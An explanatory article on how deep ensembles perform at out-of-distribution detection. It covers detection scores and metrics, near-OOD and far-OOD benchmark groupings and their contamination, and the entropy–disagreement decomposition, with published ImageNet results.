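# Deep ensembles on near- and far-out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

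## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with one network or several

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. Inputs that do belong to one of those classes are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier that sorts photographs of garden birds into twenty species will assign one of those species even to a photograph of a squirrel. An OOD detector is meant to flag that photograph so that nobody relies on the label.

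Many detectors compute their score from a single trained network. A deep ensemble takes more computation because it trains several networks separately on the same data and averages their predictions. A common claim is that ensembles do well on inputs that look nothing like the training data (far-OOD) and badly on new classes that resemble the training classes (near-OOD). "Well" and "badly" can refer to at least three measurements: how cleanly the ensemble separates OOD from in-distribution inputs, where it ranks among other detectors, and how much it improves on a single network. An ensemble can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might get a poor absolute score on a hard set of images and still outperform every other detector.

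### From class probabilities to a detector

Most classifiers rest on what Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, call the closed-world assumption: every input at test time comes from the same distribution as the training data. The output layer enforces it. Take a network that tells cats from dogs. It first turns an image into features, a list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The last layer combines the features into logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts the logits v₁, …, v_K into probabilities:

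p_k = exp(v_k) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K))

In a cat-versus-dog classifier, logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Logits of 1 and −2 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so there is no way to express "neither". Given a photograph of an airplane, the network has to divide all its probability between cat and dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may well put nearly all the probability on one class if the airplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

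The simplest detector uses these probabilities anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top-ranked class, and treated a low value as a sign that an input was misclassified or out-of-distribution. The MSP is misleading as a literal measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the MSP averaged 91%. They attributed this overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in probability. The MSP can still be useful for detection as long as real digits tend to get higher values than noise does.

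Entropy is a close relative of MSP that takes in the whole list of probabilities:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the 95/5 split above has an entropy of about 0.2, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy can each be used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by setting a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that computes a score S(x) for an input x, flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and otherwise accepts it as in-distribution (ID). Entropy can serve as S directly, but MSP must first be reversed, for example by using 1 − MSP, so that a higher score means a more suspect input. Both detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they use an already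 trained classifier without changing it.

### New classes and altered images

Suppose the cat-and-dog network receives a blurry photograph of a dog and a sharp one of an airplane. The blurry dog is an example of covariate shift, because the image looks different from the training images but "dog" is still the right answer. The airplane is an example of semantic shift, because it belongs to a new class and neither "cat" nor "dog" is right.

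Zhang and colleagues use the term OOD only for semantic shift. They count the blurry dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Others use the term more loosely, and Li and colleagues list both kinds of shift under OOD detection. The difference matters when reading results because a dataset of new classes often also differs from the training images in style. A detector can then score highly by detecting the difference in style alone, a complaint that Yang and colleagues report about early benchmarks.

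### AUROC and FPR@95

Two measures dominate the published tables, and a small invented example is enough to show how both work. Suppose a ten-class classifier, with 1 − MSP as the score, gives these values to five ID and five OOD images:

| Images | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 |
| OOD | 0.04, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Four of the OOD images are well separated from the ID images. The network was 96% confident about the fifth, so it falls among the ID images.

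AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. The OOD image at 0.04 scores higher than one ID image, and the other four OOD images score higher than all five ID images, so the OOD image has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. A tied pair would count as half (*In or Out?*, 2023). A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

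The area under the curve gives the same number. The curve plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold is lowered. Here it reaches 80% of OOD images with no ID images wrongly flagged, then stays flat until the threshold reaches 0.04, by which point four of the five ID images have been wrongly flagged. The area is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84.

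FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. Its value depends on which class is treated as positive. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must be low enough to flag 95% of OOD images. With five OOD images, that means all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.04, which also flags four of the five ID images and gives an FPR@95 of 80%. If ID is the positive class, the same detector must accept 95% of ID images. A threshold just above 0.20 accepts all five, along with one OOD image, so FPR@95 is 20%.

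Papers disagree on whether ID or OOD should be the positive class. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and some that never state their choice. The two editions of the main benchmark also differ, with Yang and colleagues taking ID as positive in the original OpenOOD and Zhang and colleagues taking OOD as positive in version 1.5. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) takes ID as positive and reports a false negative rate, FNR@95, noting that earlier work with the classes swapped called the same quantity FPR@95. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still treats ID as positive. Two FPR@95 figures are comparable only if they use the same convention.

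AUROC avoids the problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores does not change the outcome of any pairwise comparison.

The conventions also require different data. Setting a threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data, but setting it to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of OOD inputs, which a deployed system does not have in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs at a fixed threshold. They used ODIN, a post-hoc detector that builds on MSP, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and set one threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, another set of small object photographs, the AUROC was 99.1% and the detector missed 4.3% of the images. On SVHN, a set of photographed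 house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9% and the detector missed 50.9%.

By these measures, the noise result looks less bad for MSP. The MNIST network that was 91% confident on random noise still gave an AUROC of 90% for telling noise from digits. For telling digits from notMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 85%, with an average MSP of 92% on the letters.

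### Building a deep ensemble

The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains M networks, called members, with M = 5 as the recommended default. All members have the same design and train on the entire training set, but they start from different random weights and process the training examples in different random orders. Because training a neural network can end in many different solutions, this randomness was enough to make the members worth combining.

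Bagging, an older way of making members differ, trains each one on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their experiments bagging made results worse. The training loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities are the best possible answer. The usual cross-entropy loss is one. They also tried adversarial training, which adds copies of the training images, each altered slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It is optional, and on SVHN its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave out adversarial training and define a deep ensemble by random starts and data shuffling alone.

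To classify an image, the ensemble runs all M members and averages their probabilities with equal weight:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × (p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x))

Suppose five cat-and-dog members look at the airplane and give "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 10%, 85% and 20%. Each member is at least 80% sure of its answer. The average is 60% cat and 40% dog, so the MSP of the ensemble is 60%, and a threshold that would have let every single member through can now catch the image. If all five had given 95% cat, the average would be 95% and the ensemble would have been no help. Averaging can therefore expose overconfidence that the members do not share, and it leaves shared overconfidence where it was. (The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into a part for the members' own uncertainty and a part for their disagreement.)

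Averaging the predictions of several networks also improves ordinary classification. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five. However, five networks have five times as many parameters to train, store and run.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" tested ensembles on unknown classes in three ways. Networks trained on MNIST digits were shown NotMNIST letters, networks trained on SVHN house numbers were shown the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and networks trained on ImageNet's dog classes were shown its other classes. The two smaller tests compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and averages the results. On the letters, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions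 rose much faster as networks were added than dropout's did as runs were added. Dropout also left a cluster of letters with entropy near zero, meaning it confidently misread them as digits. The SVHN test showed the same pattern, and in the ImageNet test, uncertainty on the non-dog images grew with ensemble size.

The evidence consists of entropy histograms, with no detection metrics such as AUROC or FPR@95. The histograms start at M = 1, so they show a gain over a single network. They do not show how ensembles compare with detectors such as MSP on a single network, because the comparison does not include those detectors.

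Examples in the appendix bear more directly on the common claim. Ensemble members agreed most on the NotMNIST letter "I" and some versions of "J", which resemble a handwritten 1, and disagreed strongly on letters that looked unlike any digit. We would expect this pattern if ensembles struggle with OOD inputs close to a training class, but it comes from only a few rows of example images, so it is suggestive at most.

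### Why members might disagree on unfamiliar inputs

The usual explanation for the pattern is that all members fit the same training data, so they have to make similar predictions near that data. Training doesn't constrain them far from the data, so their different initial weights lead to different predictions. On this account, disagreement should grow with distance from the training data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted five networks to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve, and the ensemble improved the uncertainty estimate most away from those points. Xia and Bouganis observe that demonstrations of this effect tend to use toy data with few dimensions, and they tested it on ImageNet photographs. An image has many thousands of dimensions, and ensemble members that share a design and a training set may well learn the same features and make the same mistake on the same image.

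Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that disagreement among members reflects uncertainty about which network fits the training data best, and this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited training photographs of cats and dogs, it would vanish, but airplanes would be just as unfamiliar as before. When they varied the amount of training data for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse with more data, approaching the level of a single network. However, that experiment used a statistical approximation to uncertainty in the last layer only, and separately trained networks may keep more of their differences.

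One hypothesis is that ensemble members agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Testing this on images requires out-of-distribution (OOD) sets that differ in how closely they resemble the training classes.

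## How benchmarks separate near from far inputs

OpenOOD is a codebase and a fixed collection of test datasets that lets researchers run many detectors under the same conditions. For each set of training classes, it sorts the OOD datasets into a near group and a far group and reports an average score for each group. Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues rearranged it for version 1.5. These are the groups for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class ImageNet:

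| Training classes | Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1 | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.5 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

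CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object and scene. One of its classes is "pickup truck", which a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to detect as new even though CIFAR-10 has a truck class. The far group differs much more obviously from CIFAR-10. It contains digits, house numbers, close-ups of patterns such as stripes (Textures) and photographs of places (Places365). For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near group and the far group stays the same.

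In the ImageNet benchmark's near group, SSB-hard is the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. OpenOOD's copy has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes. In the far group, iNaturalist consists of plant photographs, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of images that human labellers judged to be OOD.

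### Near by style, by content or by difficulty

Yang and colleagues define near-OOD datasets as those with only semantic shift, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have obvious covariate shift. Taken literally, this definition classes datasets as near or far by their style. In their benchmark for MNIST digits, the near group includes FashionMNIST, whose clothing images don't look much like digits but have the same kind of background.

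Zhang and colleagues classify datasets as near or far from CIFAR by what the images show. The near datasets show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far datasets show digits, patterns and scenery. The far images differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level statistics as well as in meaning.

For ImageNet, the benchmark paper groups datasets by how well detectors did on them instead of by content, because with 1,000 varied training classes it is often unclear what counts as close. The hard datasets form the near group. The paper then cites the large gap in AUROC between the groups as a sign that they differ in difficulty. But sorting by difficulty produces such a gap whatever makes the datasets difficult, so the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is partly true by construction on ImageNet.

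In the ImageNet benchmark, near-OOD datasets are harder than far-OOD datasets partly because the datasets were grouped by difficulty, but the harder ones also contain classes that are close in meaning to ImageNet's. SSB-hard consists of classes selected by their distance from ImageNet's classes in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. The CIFAR benchmarks were not grouped by difficulty, and their near-OOD inputs can be easier to detect than their far-OOD inputs. MSP on a CIFAR-100 network got an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD.

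For ensembles, the sorting mostly affects absolute scores, and much less their rank or their gain over a single network.

### Datasets that changed groups

Textures is the only dataset that stayed in the same ImageNet group in both versions. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O moved from near to far, and the two versions' near groups share no datasets. A near-OOD score on ImageNet from 2022 is therefore based partly on images that now count as far, so comparing it with a version 1.5 score doesn't show whether detectors have got better or worse.

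The move also shows that the definitions can classify the same dataset differently. Photographs of plants are near ImageNet in photographic style, but they turned out to be among the easier datasets to detect, which makes them far when the criterion is difficulty.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores are easier to compare between versions 1 and 1.5. The near datasets are the same, although Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning detectors. In the far group, SVHN replaced FashionMNIST. Version 1.5 averages results over three training runs, while version 1 reported a single run, so small differences between the versions may be noise.

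Version 1.5 also keeps the categories of OOD images used in training separate from the test categories. In version 1 they overlapped, so methods that train on sample OOD images had already seen some of the test categories. Ordinary deep ensembles see no OOD images in training, so the overlap would have put them at a disadvantage.

### Training classes hidden in OOD datasets

Yang and colleagues removed images showing training classes from the OOD datasets. They deleted 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 2,502 for the CIFAR-100 benchmark. They also deleted 1,305 of about 36,500 images from Places365. Version 1.5 makes almost the same deletions for CIFAR-10.

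With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, overlap is much harder to avoid. For *In or Out?*, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD test sets for ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they found this share of images that showed an ImageNet class:

| Dataset | Images showing an ID class | Group in version 1 | Group in version 1.5 |
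|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 57.0% | near | not used |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | not used | near |
| Textures | 25.6% | far | far |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | near | not used |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | near | far |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | near | far |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the whole class belongs to a training class under another name. For example, SSB-hard has "rainbow lorikeet" and ImageNet has "lorikeet". Other contamination is incidental, meaning that an image happens to show something from an ImageNet class. An image labelled "striped" in Textures may show a zebra, and an image labelled "table knife" may also show a plate.

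Yang and colleagues describe their near-OOD datasets for ImageNet as carefully curated to exclude in-distribution (ID) classes. The count casts doubt on that for ImageNet-O and probably for Species. However, they used only 10,000 images from Species, and that subset may be cleaner than the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing anything from SSB-hard or Textures.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the damage. Suppose a share c of an "OOD" dataset is really ID, and those images get the same spread of scores as ordinary ID images. They will then score higher in half of their pairs, so a detector with a true AUROC of A gets

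measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 50%

With c at 41.6%, even a perfect detector scores only 79.2% on SSB-hard. The ceilings are 87.2% for Textures, 97.6% for OpenImage-O and 98.8% for iNaturalist. The version 1.5 ceilings therefore average 89.6% for the near group, if NINCO is clean, and 94.5% for the far group, so contamination alone could produce a gap of about five points. The true ceilings are probably higher, because an image with a training object half-hidden in the background doesn't look like an ordinary ID photograph and may well get a higher OOD score than one.

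Contamination can also distort the ranking. One test photograph shows a flying fox in front of oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the MSP detector accepted the image, which was scored as an error. A weaker network classified the image as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected it, which was scored as correct. When Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed such images, the two detectors they plotted improved by different amounts. On Species, the reported improvement in false positive rate was 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance, a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Since ensembles usually classify more accurately than single networks, contamination may make their benefit look smaller than it is.

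NINCO is a test set screened to exclude objects from ImageNet's 1,000 training classes. The researchers first chose challenging and varied classes, mostly from the Species dataset, and checked each one against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy. ImageNet's "orangutan" class formally refers to the Bornean species, but NINCO also excludes Sumatran orangutans because people call those orangutans too. It allows the northern elephant seal, which has no external ears and so is not a sea lion. The researchers then inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the training classes, and dropped any image they were unsure about.

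Even with clean labels, NINCO's classes vary widely in difficulty. A strong detector, Mahalanobis distance on a large pretrained network, was set to accept 95% of ID images. It also accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it classified as bagels. It did far better on other classes. A single near-OOD average hides these differences, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein recommend publishing results for each class.

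Hand-checked data has since become more common. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a larger manually curated set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. ImageNet-OOD is meant to test semantic shift against ImageNet-1K, and its size makes it a possible alternative to SSB-hard.

### Choosing near classes from a tree

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) uses class hierarchies to decide which classes are near, without running a detector. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. From each superclass, the benchmark randomly picks two classes for training and keeps the other three as near-OOD. A network might learn roses and tulips and then have to recognise orchids, poppies and sunflowers as new. All the images come from the same dataset,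 so the new classes differ little in style from the training classes, and a detector can't rely on style to identify them.

Near-ImageNet-200 contains 200 classes randomly selected from ImageNet classes that share a WordNet parent with one of the 200 training classes. For example, "can opener" was a candidate because it shares the parent "hand tool" with the training class "plunger". The dataset has 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set.

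Their far datasets contain food, everyday objects and places. From each one, they removed any class whose name matched an ImageNet class or one of its close relatives in the tree. The name check allowed for differences in plurals and spacing ("cup cakes" and "cupcake"), but because it only compares labels, it cannot detect unlabeled ImageNet objects in an image, such as a plate next to a knife. Near-ImageNet-200 has the same weakness.

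Two different training sets are called ImageNet-200. Kim and colleagues built theirs from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, keeping the images at full resolution. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of ImageNet objects in unusual styles, and tested against SSB-hard and NINCO. Near-OOD scores "on ImageNet-200" can therefore refer to different training classes and test images.

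The benchmarks also differ in what a detector has to find. In what Kim and colleagues call "unknown detection", the detector must separate correctly classified ID images from both OOD images and misclassified ID images. A detector can do well on this task by catching the misclassified images, so its overall score is a weaker measure of OOD detection than the near and far scores are.

Kim and colleagues found that the usual copy of LSUN, a set of scene photographs popular as a far-OOD test for CIFAR networks, contained noise from careless resizing. Published results for Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against LSUN reached an AUROC of 98.2%. When Kim and colleagues resized the images properly and tested a network trained on their 40 CIFAR classes, they got 51.8%, close to guessing. The training classes differ, so resizing may not explain the whole drop, but the results suggest that some impressive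 far-OOD scores measured the detection of resizing noise. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out the flawed copy for that reason.

### Measuring distance in steps

Any split into near and far needs a cutoff. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Labels do not determine where the cutoff belongs. For example, ImageNet-21K has both "African elephant" and "African bush elephant", and a photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt that belongs to a training class. They propose measuring how far an image has shifted without deciding whether it is OOD.

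One method uses CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar features. The method multiplies each feature vector by a matrix W and splits the result into a semantic half, meant to capture what an image shows, and a covariate half, meant to capture how it looks. It learns W from text alone. For example, given the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a gasket", W should put the two dog captions close together in the semantic half and the two photo captions close together in the covariate half. Because CLIP aligns text with images, the same W also works on images.

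The semantic shift of a test image x is then its distance from the most similar training-class image z:

D_sem(x) = min over z of dist(x_sem, z_sem)

The covariate shift uses the other half of the vector in the same way. Long and colleagues divided ImageNet-21K by eight levels of each shift into 64 subsets, and tested detectors on a network trained on ImageNet-1K.

For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. With MSP, it changed by an average of 5.6 points per semantic level but only 2.0 points per covariate level. This is better evidence that close classes are hard to detect than the gap between OpenOOD's ImageNet groups, because detector performance did not influence the grouping here. The size of the rise is less certain, since the lowest level includes subspecies of animals in the training set, and many of those subspecies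 would count as ID under NINCO's rules. The measurement also depends on similarity as computed by CLIP, which may not match human judgment.

Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, didn't follow the pattern and changed by only about one point per semantic level. Long and colleagues suspect that these two rely on low-level image features that CLIP doesn't pick up. The eight detectors in their main comparison each use a single network, so there is no matching curve for ensembles. Such a curve would test the common claim much more directly than two averages can.

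Covariate shift, here a change in style, made inputs harder to detect in some tests and easier in others. Within ImageNet-21K, nearly all the detectors did slightly worse as style moved away from the training images. When Long and colleagues generated images in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors did better with more covariate shift. Their explanation is that a mild change in style makes it harder for the network to identify the object, while an extreme one looks unfamiliar in itself. Generated images were also easier to detect at low semantic levels, probably because the networks picked up on signs that they were generated.

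### Known classes in unfamiliar styles

A detector that reacts to style will also flag familiar objects that happen to look unusual. Standard benchmarks do not penalise this, because their ID test images look like the training images. The full-spectrum setting in OpenOOD v1.5 penalises it by adding altered or newly collected images of the training classes to the ID side, which the detector has to accept. The OOD datasets stay the same. The added images come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity), ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2 (a new collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes).

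Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, which groups the training classes into broader categories, had the smallest near-OOD drop, but it started lower and ended at 66.2%. Training on randomly altered images helped, and the best combination of training and detector reached 69.7%. The near-OOD images were the same as before, so a detector's near-OOD score depends on the variety of the ID images as well as on how close the new classes are.

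Zhang and colleagues also give a practical reason for accepting the blurry dog: rejecting it throws away the network's ability to cope with blur. This argument is more convincing when the network does cope, but the standard network's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary test images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ID images. If the network calls the blurry dog a cat, flagging the image prevents a mistake, yet the flag counts as an error in the full-spectrum score. Kim and colleagues treat misclassified images as unknowns, so the same flag would be correct under their rule.

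## Ensemble entropy and disagreement as detection scores

An ensemble's OOD score can be the entropy of the averaged prediction (ensemble entropy), the mean entropy of the members' separate predictions (average entropy), or a measure of how far those predictions differ (disagreement). Xia and Bouganis found that disagreement usually did worse than either kind of entropy on ImageNet photographs, and that it fell furthest behind on some of the inputs that look least like the training images. This is surprising if members diverge on unfamiliar inputs, because disagreement measures that divergence and leaves out any doubt that the members share.

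### How the three scores are related

The three scores satisfy an exact identity:

ensemble entropy = average entropy + disagreement

To derive it, let p_mk be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average of that probability over the M members. Ensemble entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

The p̄_k in front of the logarithm is itself an average over members, so writing it out gives

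H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log p̄_k

Now replace log p̄_k with log p_mk − log(p_mk / p̄_k), which is the same number. The sum separates into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / p̄_k)

The first part is average entropy. In the second part, the sum over k is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member m's prediction from the ensemble's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Disagreement is therefore the mean KL divergence of the members from their average. Because disagreement can't be negative, ensemble entropy is never smaller than average entropy. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also uses disagreement, defined this way, to measure ensemble diversity.

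Most papers call disagreement "mutual information". Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, explain that the information is between a randomly chosen ensemble member and a class drawn from that member's probabilities. Disagreement measures how much knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the class, on average. It is zero when all members assign the same probabilities.

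A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising the split and Smith and Gal (2018) with popularising it. On the usual reading, average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the networks have failed to learn. Networks trained only on cats and dogs have not learned about airplanes, so on this reading disagreement is the score to use for OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis deliberately leave the two kinds of uncertainty out of their discussion and compare the scores on the detection task itself.

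### Three cases with two members

The cat-and-dog classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Each pair below gives a member's probabilities for cat and dog, and the entropies use natural logarithms:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
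| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.024 |

When both members predict (0.5, 0.5) for cat and dog, each is maximally uncertain and they agree completely. When one gives cat a probability of 99% and the other gives dog 99%, the average is again (0.5, 0.5). Ensemble entropy is therefore the same for both images, while disagreement rises from zero to nearly its maximum. When the members predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), both favor cat, and almost all of the ensemble entropy comes from the uncertainty within each prediction.

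Suppose the image that got (0.5, 0.5) from both members is an airplane, and the one that got (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) is a blurry cat. Ensemble entropy ranks the airplane as more suspect, 0.693 against 0.611. Disagreement wrongly ranks the cat as more suspect, 0.024 against 0. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the known defects of mutual information, which does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

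The entropy of a real prediction can come from both sources. The five members gave an airplane "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 10%, 85% and 20%. Their ensemble entropy is 0.67, the sum of 0.35 average entropy and 0.32 disagreement.

### Why unsure members cannot disagree much

No prediction over K classes has an entropy above ln K, and that includes the averaged prediction. Subtracting average entropy from both sides gives a ceiling on disagreement:

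disagreement ≤ ln K − average entropy

With two classes, members whose entropy averages 0.6 can have a disagreement of at most 0.093. Members disagree strongly only when they put high probability on different classes, so members that spread their probability evenly can't disagree strongly.

Christensen and colleagues also give an upper bound on disagreement, which is the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five members and 200 classes, disagreement is at most ln 5, or 1.61, while ensemble entropy can reach ln 200, or 5.30.

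This weakens the argument from the first ceiling when there are many classes. With five members and 200 classes, ln K − average entropy falls below 1.61, the most that five members can disagree, only when average entropy exceeds 3.69. Each member could spread its probability evenly over a separate block of 40 classes, and the five would still reach that maximum. In practice, members probably spread their probability over the same few similar classes, which keeps disagreement low even where the ceiling would allow more, but this depends on what the networks learn and isn't guaranteed by the algebra.

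Disagreement also can vary only slightly when members are nearly certain of the same class. If four members give 100% to dog and the fifth gives 90% to dog and 10% to cat, average entropy is 0.065 and disagreement is 0.033. Christensen and colleagues prove for two classes that no other set of five predictions with the same ensemble entropy has more disagreement, and they conjecture a similar limit for more classes. Disagreement is therefore smaller than average entropy and closely tied to it when members are nearly certain.

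Disagreement is therefore low both for images that all members confidently assign to the same class and for images on which all members give nearly uniform predictions. However, detection requires a score that keeps rising as inputs become less like the training data.

### Five ResNets and nine OOD sets

Xia and Bouganis trained five copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on the 200 ImageNet classes that Kim and colleagues selected. The training set has 249,204 images, according to a companion paper, Xia and Bouganis (2022). A single network misclassified 19.0% of the test images on average, and the ensemble misclassified 16.3%.

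Xia and Bouganis tested nine OOD sets. Near-ImageNet-200 is the clearest near-OOD set. Caltech-45 contains objects from 45 other categories, and OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures also appear in OpenOOD. The two medical sets are Colorectal, which has microscope images of cancer tissue, and Colonoscopy, which has video frames of gut lesions. For Noise, they generated 10,000 squares of random pixels with varying contrast and enlarged them from random sizes, so some look like fine static and others like soft blotches. ImageNet-O contains images that an earlier ResNet confidently misclassified.

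These are the AUROCs, in percent. The last column subtracts the single network's entropy score from the ensemble's disagreement score:

| OOD set | Entropy, single network | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.18 | 79.70 | 79.75 | 77.94 | −0.24 |
| Caltech-45 | 86.13 | 88.15 | 88.22 | 83.75 | −2.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.21 | 88.14 | 88.29 | 83.46 | −2.75 |
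| iNaturalist | 89.64 | 91.05 | 91.67 | 81.97 | −7.67 |
| Textures | 88.69 | 91.86 | 91.23 | 88.43 | −0.26 |
| Colonoscopy | 92.94 | 95.22 | 95.26 | 89.11 | −3.83 |
| Colorectal | 91.95 | 93.63 | 93.97 | 82.14 | −9.81 |
| Noise | 83.61 | 86.95 | 85.67 | 84.92 | +1.31 |
| ImageNet-O | 76.51 | 79.17 | 78.56 | 79.41 | +2.90 |

On Near-ImageNet-200, disagreement among five networks was 0.24 points worse than a single network's entropy as a detection score. This difference may be due to chance, because the five single networks varied by more than that among themselves (two standard deviations came to 1.2 points). On iNaturalist's plant photographs, disagreement was 7.67 points worse, far more than the single networks' spread of 0.8 points.

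The usual explanation predicts the opposite, that disagreement should gain on single-network entropy as the images become more distant. But the shortfall doesn't grow steadily with distance either. Textures are at least as far from ordinary object photographs as iNaturalist's plants, yet the gap on Textures was only 0.26 points. On Noise, disagreement was slightly ahead, but the single networks varied by 5.3 points on that set.

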